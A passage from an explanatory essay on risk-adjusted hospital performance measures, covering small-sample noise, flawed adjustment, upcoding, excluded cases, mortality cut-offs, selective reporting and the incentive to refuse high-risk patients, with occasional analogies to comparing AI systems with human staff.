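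*What is a performance outlier?* (Shahian and Normand, 2015) points out that the same thing happens in a state with few heart surgery programmes, where one very bad hospital raises the expected death rate it is judged against. One remedy is to calculate each provider's benchmark from the results of all the others.

Nearly all medical report cards use indirect standardization. Direct standardization seems better for comparing providers, but it needs every provider's success rate for every kind of case, which becomes impossible with many risk factors. *Direct risk standardisation* tried it on 146 English hospitals, and every hospital had no patients for some combinations of risk factors. The combinations a hospital did have often made up less than 80% of the reference population. The proposed solution is to standardize by predicted risk instead of by each combination. The choice of method affects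 which hospitals look bad, since two of the eight worst under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one.

### Small numbers

Hospital 9 in Massachusetts had no deaths, which gives it a perfect ratio of observed to expected deaths, zero. But it did only 80 operations, and its patients were fairly healthy. Their expected death rate was 0.87%, so an average hospital treating the same patients would have had about an even chance of no deaths.

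A funnel plot makes this visible. It shows each provider's ratio against its size, with control limits that mark how far an average provider could stray by chance. For the observed-to-expected ratio, the limits are roughly

1 ± z / √E

where z is 1.96 for limits that contain 95% of average providers and 3.09 for limits that contain 99.8%. The limits narrow as expected deaths increase, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Hospital 13 had 8.0 expected deaths, so its upper limits are about 1.69 and 2.09. Its ratio of 1.87 is suspicious by the looser standard and unremarkable by the stricter one. The stricter one is sensible here, because among 13 perfectly average hospitals there is about an even chance that at least one will be outside the 95% limits.

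Funnel plots account only for chance. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) reports that 59 of 149 English hospital trusts were outside the 99.8% limits for deaths in hospital in 2008–09. Fewer than one would be expected there by chance alone. The plot cannot show whether the rest were there because the quality of care varied widely or because the risk adjustment missed a lot. An AI system that handles a million cases will often present the same problem, because almost any difference from the benchmark will be statistically significant, including those that are too small to matter or that come from faulty adjustment.

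Shrinkage is another answer to small numbers. It pulls each provider's result toward the average, and pulls hardest where there is least data. A simple version replaces O/E with

(O + a) / (E + a)

where a is larger if providers truly differ little. Suppose a is 20, which corresponds to true ratios that typically differ from 1 by about 22%. Hospital 13's ratio then falls from 1.87 to 1.25, and hospital 9's rises from 0 to 0.97. A hospital with ten times as many expected and actual deaths as hospital 13 would keep a ratio of 1.70.

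Statisticians usually do this with a hierarchical model. It gives each hospital its own constant in place of b0, treats those constants as draws from a normal distribution, and estimates the distribution's spread from the data. This produces fewer false alarms, but it also makes a small hospital with bad results look close to average. Normand and Shahian note that the standard version assumes that death rates are unrelated to how many patients a hospital treats. That is nearly true of bypass surgery. For heart attacks, Chicago Booth's *Hospital Ratings Are Deeply Flawed. Can They Be Fixed?* reports that the predictions of Medicare's model were right on average only after researchers added hospital volume and other features. In practice, the assumption may do harm only at very small hospitals. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* (2020) compared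 Medicare's usual method with one that pulls estimates toward different targets, and star ratings agreed fairly well except at the hospitals with the fewest cases. Medicare already withholds results based on fewer than 25 cases.

### Severity missing from the data

Risk-adjustment models can only account for factors that someone recorded. When the US government first published hospital death rates in 1986, critics noticed that a hospice was among the institutions with high mortality.

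The gaps in risk adjustment are usually less obvious. A heart that pumps weakly makes angioplasty more dangerous, but the British records lacked this measurement for 50.7% of patients, and for 67.4% of those who needed the procedure most urgently. McAllister and colleagues left it out of their model, partly because including it raised the discrimination score only from 0.848 to 0.852. That is a weak reason to omit it when comparing hospitals, because the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk across the whole country and would hardly reflect an error at one hospital. Suppose that a weak heart doubles the risk of death, and that 10% of patients nationally have one but 30% of patients at one hospital do. With average care, that hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 1.3/1.1, or 1.18.

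### Errors at the top of the risk range

Risk models have the least data on the patients doctors most fear taking. In Massachusetts, only 0.9% of bypass patients, about 41 people, had surgery within six hours of a heart attack. Their odds of dying in the model were 9.9 times those of patients without a heart attack, but the uncertainty range was 2.4 to 26.6.

Adding up risk factors can also give the wrong risk for extreme cases. McAllister and colleagues found that a model without extra terms predicted too much risk for some patients with two serious risk factors, such as older patients in shock, and they added negative terms to correct this. Hospitals that treat such patients look better than they should when predicted risk is too high, and worse when it is too low. Suppose a cardiologist of average skill does 200 planned procedures with a risk of 0.6% and takes ten emergency patients whose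 true risk is 40% but whose predicted risk is 30%. The model would predict 4.2 deaths, but the cardiologist would average 5.2. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths would be 1.24 because the model underestimated the emergency patients' risk.

How often this happens is disputed. Normand and Shahian cite an analysis by Edward Hannan and colleagues, which concluded that modern models do protect New York's bypass surgeons who accept high-risk patients. If so, many surgeons who turned patients away were avoiding a penalty that did not exist. The British audit more cautiously excluded patients who were already on a ventilator, a sign of cardiac arrest outside hospital, partly out of concern that including them would make doctors too reluctant to treat them.

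### The constant risk fallacy

Risk adjustment leaves some bias in place when a risk factor is missing, and it can add bias when a recorded factor means different things at different providers. The usual models assume that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere, which the health researcher Jon Nicholl named the constant risk fallacy.

In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) use two imaginary hospitals to show how incomplete records can distort risk adjustment. Each has 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, the same care and the same 1,500 deaths, but hospital B often fails to record patients' other illnesses. Its patients therefore look healthier than they are, and its expected deaths fall from 1,500 to 743. English ratios are multiplied by 100, so hospital A scores 100 and hospital B scores 202, although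 the raw figures had compared them fairly.

The fallacy can also arise when records are accurate. Emergency patients are generally sicker than others, so a model predicts more deaths among them. If one hospital admits people with minor injuries as emergencies, the model overestimates those patients' risk and makes the hospital's results look better than they are.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four hospitals in the English West Midlands. One had a low mortality ratio of 88, and the others had ratios between 123 and 143. The hospital with the low ratio recorded the most additional illness per patient, although its length of stay and raw death rate did not suggest that its patients were sicker. The illness score meant different things at different hospitals, but these differences shrank as all four began to record more diagnoses. Emergency admission was the bigger problem.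 The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%, and these patients died less than half as often as those who stayed longer.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, also found that the effect of urgent admission on mortality differed between Dutch hospitals in 19 of 50 diagnosis models. The effect of other illnesses differed in seven. Chance alone would produce two or three such differences for each factor.

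Mohammed and colleagues suggest a simple test for spotting risky variables, which is whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex pass this test, but the number of recorded illnesses does not. Direct measurements are also fairly safe, which is why *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* builds a risk model from blood tests and vital signs. One hospital may label an unconscious patient as a stroke case and another may label the same patient as a fainting case, but both should get much the same blood result.

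The same check is useful for AI systems. If an AI system and human staff each grade the difficulty of their own cases, "hard" may mean different things, and adjusting for it could make the comparison worse. Adjusting for a customer's account history or the age of a code repository would be safer, because neither depends on who handles the case.

### Adjusting for harm the provider caused

Suppose a hospital would be expected to have 20 deaths among 1,000 patients, but poor care gives 50 of them pneumonia and ten more die as a result. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths should be 30/20, or 1.5. If the model treats pneumonia as an illness patients arrived with, expected deaths rise to about 30 and the ratio falls to about 1.0. Normand and Shahian warn of this problem in billing records, which often list everything a patient had by the time of discharge. The solution is to record which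 conditions were present on admission.

Bottle and colleagues give a less obvious case. Adjusting for repeat operations hides a surgeon's mistake if that surgeon botched the first operation, even though the adjustment seems fair because repeat operations are riskier than first ones.

Poverty is harder to classify. It passes the check that Mohammed and colleagues propose, because a patient's home address does not depend on the hospital. But poor patients may do worse because a hospital serves them badly, for instance by not providing translators. Adjusting for poverty would then hide the hospital's poor service, while leaving it out would penalize hospitals whose poor patients arrive in worse health than the other risk factors show. As with the coding agents' commit counts, we can't tell from the data alone whether to adjust.

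### Too little overlap

If one hospital treats a kind of patient that another never sees, there are no data on how the second would do with such patients. A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other patients. In Shahian and Normand's example, only one of two neighbouring hospitals might have a patient in their eighties with kidney failure and chronic liver disease who needs an emergency heart valve replacement.

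The invented AI system handled 100 hard cases and succeeded in 60% of them. With so few hard cases, chance alone could move its directly standardized rate of 81.0% by about four points either way. If it had handled no hard cases, its rate on the common caseload could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, because its 95% success rate on easy cases does not show how often it would succeed on hard ones.

Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, checked whether 14 Massachusetts hospitals with 4,393 bypass patients treated similar enough patients to be compared. They used propensity scores, which estimate from a patient's characteristics how likely that patient was to be treated at one hospital rather than elsewhere. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those of all the others combined, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different to compare.

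### Why adjusted ratios make poor rankings

An indirectly standardized ratio compares a provider with an average performer on that provider's own cases. Two providers' ratios are therefore based on different sets of cases, and the provider with the higher ratio is not necessarily the better one.

Pouw and colleagues show how far apart the ratios of equally good hospitals can be. In their example, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die at each of two hospitals, while the national model predicts 6% and 2%. Hospital A has 20% urgent patients and hospital B has 80%, so their ratios, again multiplied by 100, are 136 and 61.

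This can happen with AI systems too. Suppose a second system is exactly as good as the first, succeeding on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, but half of its cases are hard. Against the same pooled benchmark, its ratio is 775/821.25, or 0.944, compared with the first system's 0.986. The second system looks worse only because it handles more hard cases, on which both systems are weak.

The distortion depends on how much caseloads differ. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and every hospital stayed in the same group (better than expected, worse than expected, or neither). When they did the same for patients' other illnesses, eight hospitals changed group, and one fell from 23rd place to 57th. AI systems and people often divide work by difficulty on purpose,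 so their caseloads are likely to differ more than those of Dutch hospitals.

Rankings remain attractive because they are easy to read. In *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, Sander, Emmert and colleagues (2015) asked 2,027 people in Germany to pick the best hospital from report cards based on risk-adjusted death rates. On average, about 61% chose the one with the lowest rate. The researchers found that ranking hospitals by performance helped, though they expected substantial difficulties in doing it. Shahian and Normand raise a more basic objection to such comparisons. Despite its name, Medicare's Hospital Compare website had figures that supported comparing a hospital only with a hypothetical average hospital, not with another actual hospital.

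### Whether imperfect adjustment is better than none

The researchers behind the English ratios did not deny these problems, but argued that critics exaggerated them. Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, called the example of the two identical hospitals extreme and artificial, and said that what matters is how large the effect is in real data. There is some support for this. Leaving patients' other illnesses out of the model altogether changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of English trusts, according to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*

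Their best case is Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals that Mohammed and colleagues studied, which had a published ratio of 127 for 2005–06. According to Bottle and colleagues, the hospital put much of its effort into finding out whether poor record-keeping explained the figure, while the national regulator rated its services fair and then good. A 2008 investigation focused on emergency patients and found poor care and unnecessary deaths. Mohammed and colleagues had found that emergency admission carried more extra risk at this hospital than at the other three, and attributed such differences to admission practices, but some of the extra risk may have come from bad care. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that either admission practices or bad care can cause an unusual link between a risk factor and death, and that no statistical test can tell which is responsible.

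Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, reply that investigators might have found equally bad care at other hospitals if they had looked as hard. They also estimate that only about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. On that figure, a hospital with twice the usual number of preventable deaths would have a ratio of 1.05, and it would need about 1,500 expected deaths before that ratio fell outside 95% limits. But they accept that death rates are more informative for operations that depend heavily on skill, such as heart surgery.

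Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The company that published the ratios provided most of the funding for the defenders' unit, and the regional health authority for the four hospitals commissioned the critical study.

Risk adjustment changes verdicts. In *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates*, 23 hospitals differed significantly from the average before adjustment and only two did afterwards. It is harder to establish whether the new verdicts are more accurate, because the truth is usually unknown. Randomized trials offer a check because they need no such adjustment. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, by Jonathan Deeks and colleagues, tested four methods of adjustment on comparisons without random assignment, and none adequately removed the bias. Mohammed and colleagues, who include Deeks, add that the unadjusted results agreed better with the randomized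 ones on average. This seriously challenges the idea that some adjustment must be better than none, but it does not justify relying on raw rates where caseloads differ as much as 90% easy cases versus 30%.

A rough risk adjustment is often good enough for deciding where to look more closely, but it is much less safe for declaring a winner, partly because the result can depend on the risk model. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* repeats one writer's joke that canny hospitals might adjust their death rates in several ways and publish only the most flattering result. A company that compares its own AI system with people could do the same, unless it commits to a risk model before it sees the results.

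## Changing the record without improving the result

A provider can improve its figure after the work is done by publishing the results of whichever risk model favors it most. It can also change the records that go into the model, drop cases from the count, move a bad outcome past the date when counting stops, or choose which results count. Most of these things can also happen innocently, and the data look much the same either way.

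### Recording patients as sicker

Upcoding means recording cases as more severe than they are. Actual deaths stay the same, but expected deaths rise, so the observed-to-expected ratio falls.

Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 patients, 100 of them high-risk and 900 low-risk. The risk model predicts that 11% of the high-risk patients and 1% of the low-risk patients will die, which makes 11 + 9 = 20 expected deaths. The hospital has 20 deaths, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.00. A year later the patients, the care and the deaths are the same, but staff record 50 of the low-risk patients as high-risk. Each one adds 0.10 expected deaths, so the total rises to 25 and the ratio falls to 20/25, or 0.80.

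This assumes the analysts keep using the old risk model. If they re-estimate it from the new records, the hospital loses part of its gain and keeps the rest only because honest hospitals' adjusted results get worse. The table adds a neighbouring hospital that has identical patients and results but records everything correctly.

| | Upcoding hospital's ratio | Honest neighbour's ratio |
|---|---|---|
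| Before the upcoding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After, with the old risk model | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| After, with a model re-estimated from both hospitals' records | 0.91 | 1.11 |

The 50 mislabelled patients lower the death rate of the "high-risk" group from 11% to 9%. The neighbour then gets less credit for patients who really are high-risk, so it looks worse than average even though it has changed nothing.

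Normand and Shahian, citing a 1995 article by Greene and Wintfeld among others, warn that the most useful conditions to exaggerate are those that predict death most strongly, such as emergency status or cardiogenic shock. In the Massachusetts model for bypass surgery, shock multiplied a patient's predicted odds of dying by about 3.2, which would raise a predicted risk of 2% to about 6%. Recording an operation as urgent instead of elective multiplied the predicted odds by about 2.6, and whether an operation is urgent is more a matter of judgement than whether a patient is in shock.

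The same model grouped patients with no recorded measurement of their heart's pumping strength with those who had the weakest hearts. Leaving the field blank for a patient with a normal heart, whether carelessly or deliberately, therefore raised the predicted odds of death by about half, which could make the hospital's results look better.

Upcoding may be detectable from how often a hospital records each risk factor. *Safety in cardiac surgery*, a thesis with a chapter on gaming, compares heart surgery centres.

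| Share of patients recorded with the characteristic | All centres | Lowest centre | Highest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 30.0% | 24.8% | 33.1% |
| Unstable angina (worsening chest pain or pain at rest) | 6.2% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Neurological dysfunction | 3.5% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Previous heart surgery | 7.3% | 2.5% | 14.4% |

The share of women, which is hard to record wrongly, differs little between centres. Neurological dysfunction, which depends more on the doctor's judgement, is eight times as common at one centre as at another. But previous heart surgery, which a surgeon can hardly be mistaken about, also varies almost sixfold. Real differences between centres can evidently be very large, so an unusual figure is only a reason to check the charts.

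The clearest estimate of how much incentives change recording comes from health insurance. Private Medicare plans receive more public money for members with more serious diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that private-plan members had risk scores 6 to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. They estimate that the difference costs the public billions of dollars. The scores were highest at the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by physicians, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). This fits the incentive, because the people who record diagnoses at these insurers have a stake in the payment.

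Some of the 6 to 16% gap may be real illness that only the private plans record, because doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to list every illness. A similar gap could open when AI systems and people grade their own cases, because software can easily note every complicating detail, while a busy person notes one or two.

### Taking cases out of the count

A provider that cannot make a case look harder may be able to have it excluded from the metric. Report cards on bypass surgery often cover only "isolated" bypasses, in which the surgeon performs no other procedure. Normand and Shahian describe how a surgeon who expects a patient to do badly could add a trivial extra step, such as closing a small hole between the heart's upper chambers. The operation then counts as "bypass plus other", which the report card leaves out.

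This gaming shows up as too many minor additions and too many deaths in the "plus other" category. Massachusetts closed this particular gap by ruling that a bypass with that small repair still counts as an isolated bypass, since the repair hardly changes the risk and surgeons could have added it for a large share of patients.

A success rate often has more than one defensible denominator, and the provider chooses which to use. Suppose a fertility clinic starts 100 treatment cycles, 80 of them reach embryo transfer, and 28 end in a birth. The clinic's success rate is 28% per cycle started and 35% per transfer. Both figures are true, but a patient deciding whether to begin treatment needs the first. If the clinic abandons 20 more unpromising cycles before transfer, two of which would have led to a birth, its rate per transfer rises to 26 of 60, or 43%, while its rate per cycle started falls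 to 26%. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether to count every conversation customers began or only those they finished.

Palliative care aims to relieve suffering instead of curing. A measure may exclude patients with a palliative care code, or it may keep them and predict a high risk of death for them, as England's hospital mortality ratios do. Suppose a hospital has 120 deaths against 100 expected. Forty of the patients who died had an average predicted risk of 20%, so they account for eight of the expected deaths. The hospital now gives all 40 a palliative code.

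| Treatment of the 40 patients | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No palliative code | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Code raises their predicted risk to 70% | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Code removes them from the measure | 80 | 92 | 0.87 |

Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, cite a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths that British hospitals recorded under palliative care, and treat it as an abuse of the data. Abuse may explain part of the rise, but hospitals could also have been giving more dying patients palliative care, or recording care that they had always given. We can't distinguish these explanations from the rise alone.

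Ignoring the palliative care code would wrongly make a hospital with a large palliative ward look dangerous, much as the hospice did in the US government's first mortality figures. A reader can at least ask for the ratio with and without the palliative adjustment. If a hospital looks good only with the adjustment, somebody should check whether the coded patients actually received palliative care, and whether staff planned that care before it was obvious that the patients would die.

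### Moving deaths past the cut-off

Every outcome measure has a limit beyond which outcomes are not counted. Florence Nightingale noticed in the nineteenth century that some London hospitals discharged dying patients, who then died in another institution. Hospitals that count only deaths on their own premises still benefit from such discharges.

The choice of endpoint can matter a lot. In Cleveland, a coalition of businesses, hospitals and doctors began to publish risk-adjusted figures for deaths in hospital. David Baker and colleagues followed Medicare patients there with six conditions from 1991 to 1997, according to AHRQ's *Published reports of in-hospital deaths for certain conditions may not accurately portray*. Deaths in hospital fell significantly for four of the conditions, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points, but deaths soon after discharge rose significantly for five. For pneumonia,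 which had the largest fall in hospital deaths, 30-day mortality fell by an estimated 0.5 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 1.3, according to *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*. For stroke, 30-day mortality rose by 4.3 points.

Cleveland's hospitals had a reason to discharge everyone sooner even if they weren't trying to hide deaths, because the same reports published each hospital's average length of stay. Patients who would have died late in a longer stay then died at home or in a nursing home instead. Either way, the in-hospital death figure is misleading, and the remedy is to follow every patient for a fixed period wherever they go.

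Hospitals can also game fixed periods. If a report card counts deaths within 30 days of an operation, a hospital could keep a dying patient on life support until day 31. If hospitals did this, deaths would jump just after the cut-off.

Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) looked for such a jump in records of 595,089 American admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. The daily risk of death in hospital changed abruptly at day 6 and day 30. The day 6 change has a plausible medical explanation, because by then routine recoveries have separated from complicated ones. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear biological reason for the day 30 change and suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day measure. The evidence for this is weaker than the day 30 estimate suggests, because the uncertainty range runs from day 20 to day 35, and a change on day 22 would have nothing to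 do with a 30-day cut-off.

Qiu and colleagues found no jump in death rates after the cut-off among about 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011, and concluded that there was no sign of manipulation. But their test of individual hospitals could not have flagged any hospital. For each one, it compared the rank order of five daily death rates before the cut-off with five after it. Because they ran 158 tests, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if the probability of it arising by chance was below 0.00029. With five figures on each side, the lowest probability such a test can give is about 0.008, even if every death rate after the cut-off is higher than every rate before it.

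Their better evidence is the survival curve for all the hospitals combined, which has no visible drop around day 30. They also cite a study by May Hua and colleagues, which found no rise in deaths just after day 30 among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, where hospitals had the most reason to delay deaths. *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) later reached the conclusion in its title for bypass surgery in New York. If some hospitals were delaying many more deaths than others, a 90-day count should have exposed them. Together, these studies make it unlikely that delaying deaths past day 30 has much effect on American report cards, although it may happen in individual cases.

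Missed deaths seem to be a bigger problem. *Out-of-Hospital 30-day Deaths After Cardiac Surgery Are Often Underreported* compared New York's heart surgery registry for 2014 to 2016 with state and national death records. Deaths after discharge but within 30 days of surgery made up between 10% and 39% of all operative deaths, and the registry often lacked them. A hospital may not know that a former patient has died, but the missing death still improves its published figure.

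American heart surgeons have since adopted a definition that closes most of these gaps. According to MDedge's *Choice cardiac operative mortality definition affects outcomes reporting*, their national registry has since 2014 counted every death during the original hospital stay, even after day 30 or after a transfer to another acute hospital. It also counts every death within 30 days of the operation, even after discharge. Prolonging life support in the same hospital therefore no longer improves the figures unless the patient eventually leaves alive.

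Cut-offs measured in minutes are easier to exploit, because a small change to a recorded time can turn a miss into a success. Suppose a regulator judges an ambulance service by the share of emergencies it reaches within eight minutes, a target that English services once had. Crews reach 70 of 100 patients in time and another ten within the following minute. If a clerk records those ten as 7 minutes 59 seconds, the reported success rate rises from 70% to 80%. A chart of response times would then have a spike just below eight minutes and a gap just above.

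A spike in recorded response times just under eight minutes can also come from faster responses. Dispatchers may hurry ambulances that are about to miss the target, so some patients do get help sooner, perhaps at the expense of those who have already waited more than eight minutes. Comparing the recorded times with the vehicles' location data would show whether the ambulances had arrived by then.

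### Choosing which results count

The rules of Medicare's main performance-pay programme for doctors let a practice choose any six of nearly 300 quality measures. The programme scores about 880,000 clinicians, and scores depend on how a practice does relative to others on the same measure.

A practice that knows its results can gain a lot by choosing which ones to report. For example, a practice that is exactly average overall might have 12 measures that apply to it, with scores that scatter randomly around the average. If it accurately reports only its best six, it will on average appear 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 77% of practices.

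Normally nobody can see the scores that a practice leaves out. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (Roberts, Song and colleagues, 2021) examines an exception in an earlier version of the programme. Practices with at least 100 clinicians had to publish their patient survey scores but could choose whether those scores affected their pay. The researchers divided 301 practices into five groups by their first scores and recorded which ones opted in.

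| Share of practices that let survey scores affect their pay | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring fifth | 78.9% | 96.3% |
| Lowest-scoring fifth | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| Difference | 13.0 points | 28.4 points |

The first-year difference could easily be chance, which makes sense because practices had to decide whether to use their scores before learning them. Two years later, they knew roughly what to expect because scores changed little from year to year, and the difference was significant, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 48 points. Still, two-thirds of the lowest-scoring practices opted in. Either they were not choosing strategically or they expected to do no better on anything else.

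Roberts and colleagues found no clear evidence that requiring practices to publish performance measures improved care. They compared practices just large enough to fall under the rule with smaller ones that did not. Patients' ratings at the larger practices changed by an estimated −0.03 standard deviations relative to the others, with a range of −0.64 to +0.58, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The case for compulsory measures therefore rests on fair comparison, because patients can compare practices only if all report the same things. AI developers who decide which test scores to publish have the same freedom as practices that choose what to report.

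### What an audit can establish

Upcoding and better record-keeping can produce identical figures. In the first example, recording 50 more patients as high-risk lowered a hospital's ratio from 1.00 to 0.80. If those patients really were high-risk and staff had previously failed to record it, 0.80 is the correct ratio and last year's 1.00 was unfair to the hospital. The hospital still did not improve, because care was the same in both years. More complete records can therefore make comparisons between hospitals more accurate while making comparisons between years less accurate.

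Patients recorded as high-risk may die less often than the model predicts because healthy patients were falsely labeled high-risk or because sick patients received excellent care. An auditor has to read the charts to find out which.

Massachusetts checked its data thoroughly before it published its first report card on bypass surgery. Its data centre compared hospitals' submissions with state billing and death records and sent hospitals 114 reports of problems in their data. One set of auditors reviewed 500 cases, including every death. Three senior surgeons then reviewed 724 charts, concentrating on shock, urgency and other influential risk factors, and on operations labelled "bypass plus other". They made 835 changes, all of which required unanimous agreement. That averages more than one change per chart, but they had deliberately picked the charts and entries most open to dispute.

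This many corrections do not mean that the hospitals were cheating, because records kept honestly can also disagree. Normand and Shahian describe a Texas hospital where billing data and an audited clinical database gave different numbers of bypass operations and different death rates. The direction of the errors is a better sign of gaming, since honest mistakes should make some patients look too sick and others too healthy, while gaming should produce errors that mostly favour the hospital. Errors that favour the hospital are still only suggestive, because it may take more care to record the illnesses that help its score without inventing any.

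Auditors also need to look at patients who did well. The 50 patients whom the upcoding hospital falsely labelled high-risk each had a 1% expected risk of dying, so an audit limited to deaths would probably find none of them.

In simulations by Peter Austin and colleagues, which Normand and Shahian summarise, failing to record patients' other illnesses rarely changed which hospitals stood out, but errors in a few powerful risk factors, such as shock or kidney failure, could. This supports concentrating checks on those factors, as the Massachusetts surgeons did.

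Charts can confirm a laboratory value, a date or a death, but they are less help with a judgement such as whether an operation was urgent, because the person who made the judgement also wrote the chart. Geruso proposes giving less weight in the formula to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. But some patients with those diagnoses really are sicker, so providers would again have a reason to avoid them.

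## Why averages reward refusing cases, and Medicare's ACCESS payments

Even if records were accurate and reporting were honest, providers would still have reasons to turn patients away. Some surgeons are worse than average, some risks aren't recorded in the database, and a run of bad luck can ruin a reputation.

### Why good risk adjustment may not be enough

Dranove and colleagues, who found that report cards shifted bypass surgery toward healthier patients, give three reasons why selection can survive risk adjustment. One is that doctors know more about their patients than any database records. A record may show that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. Suppose a model correctly estimates a group's average risk of death at 10%, but a surgeon can tell that half the patients have a risk of 5% and the other half 15%. If the surgeon operates on 100 of the milder cases, the model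 predicts ten deaths and about five patients die. The observed-to-expected ratio is about 0.5, although the surgeon has no special skill.

Weak surgeons also have a reason to avoid hard cases even when the model predicts every patient's risk correctly. Their results on easy operations are nearly as good as anyone's, so doing only those operations hides their weakness. For example, a hypothetical surgeon might lose 1.1% of routine patients, against a benchmark of 1%, and 20% of very sick ones, against a benchmark of 10%.

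| The weak surgeon's 400 operations | Expected deaths | Average actual deaths | Ratio | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 routine, 100 very sick | 13 | 23.3 | 1.79 | 1.54 |
| 400 routine | 4 | 4.4 | 1.10 | 1.98 |

The surgeon would usually stand out as worse than average with the mixed caseload, but the difference would almost disappear with routine patients only. This argument holds only if skill matters more for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues call the evidence for this circumstantial, and cite a finding that sick patients are more willing to travel and pay to reach a better provider.

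The remaining reason to refuse high-risk patients is fear of bad luck. If a surgeon does 100 operations with a 1% risk of death each, the chance of at least three more deaths than expected is about 2%. Adding ten patients with a correctly predicted risk of 20% raises that chance to about 7%. Good luck is just as possible, but Dranove and colleagues argue that a surgeon loses more from a disastrous year than they gain from an unusually good one.

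This last argument depends on how surgeons think about their results. The ten sick patients raise the expected deaths from one to three, which reduces the typical chance variation in the ratio of actual to expected deaths from about 1.0 to about 0.5. A surgeon who worries about the number of deaths therefore has more to fear from these patients than one who watches the ratio.

More detailed records would reduce what surgeons know and analysts don't. They would not stop weak surgeons from hiding among easy cases.

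### What each metric rewards

Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, trace much of the problem to averaging over treated patients. In their model, an agency chooses a metric, and a provider then maximizes its score by choosing which patients to treat.

For a patient with characteristics x, let μ1(x) be the expected outcome with treatment and μ0(x) the expected outcome without it. The difference, τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x), is the benefit of treatment. For patient i, T_i is 1 if the provider treats the patient and 0 otherwise, and Y_i is the outcome. The agency sees outcomes only for treated patients, so it needs an estimate of what would have happened without treatment, μ̂0. It can then reward any of three things:

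average outcome of those treated = Σ Y_i × T_i / Σ T_i

average benefit to those treated = Σ (Y_i − μ̂0(X_i)) × T_i / Σ T_i

total benefit = Σ (Y_i − μ̂0(X_i)) × T_i

An invented example with 100 patients in each of three groups shows how much the choice matters.

| Group | Success rate with treatment | Success rate without treatment | Extra successes if all 100 are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 98% | 97% | 1 |
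| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Severe | 60% | 10% | 50 |

The next table shows what a provider does if it cares only about the metric.

| What the agency rewards | Whom the provider treats | Success rate among those treated | Extra successes | Successes among all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | Mild only | 98% | 1 | 148 |
| Average benefit | Severe only | 60% | 50 | 197 |
| Total benefit | Everyone | 79% | 91 | 238 |

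The provider that looks best by its headline rate does the least good.

The arithmetic of averages explains why. If a provider has treated n patients with an average success rate of R, one more patient whose chance of success is s changes the expected average by

(s − R) / (n + 1)

The new patient raises the average only if s is higher than R. A moderate patient would gain 40 percentage points from treatment but would lower the average of a provider that has treated only mild patients. Rewarding average benefit has the same flaw, because the moderate patient's 40-point gain would lower the average of a provider that has treated only severe patients, who gain 50 points on average. Rewarding total benefit avoids this, because each patient adds their own gain regardless of who else the provider has treated.

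Wang and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the gap between the benefit a provider delivers and the most it could have delivered. In the example, regret is 90 successes when the agency rewards average outcomes, 41 when it rewards average benefit and zero when it rewards total benefit. Rewarding average outcomes can also lead a provider to harm patients. If mild patients succeeded 99% of the time without treatment, a provider would still treat them to get its 98% success rate, resulting in one fewer success per 100 patients.

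If the provider can treat only 100 people, rewarding average benefit and rewarding total benefit both lead it to treat the severe group. If it can treat 200, rewarding total benefit leads it to treat the moderate group too, which produces 90 extra successes instead of the 50 from treating the severe group alone.

The reward for average outcomes is based on a raw success rate, which New York did not use. Perfect risk adjustment would remove the penalty for taking severe patients, but an average provider would still gain nothing by treating them, even though these patients benefit most from treatment.

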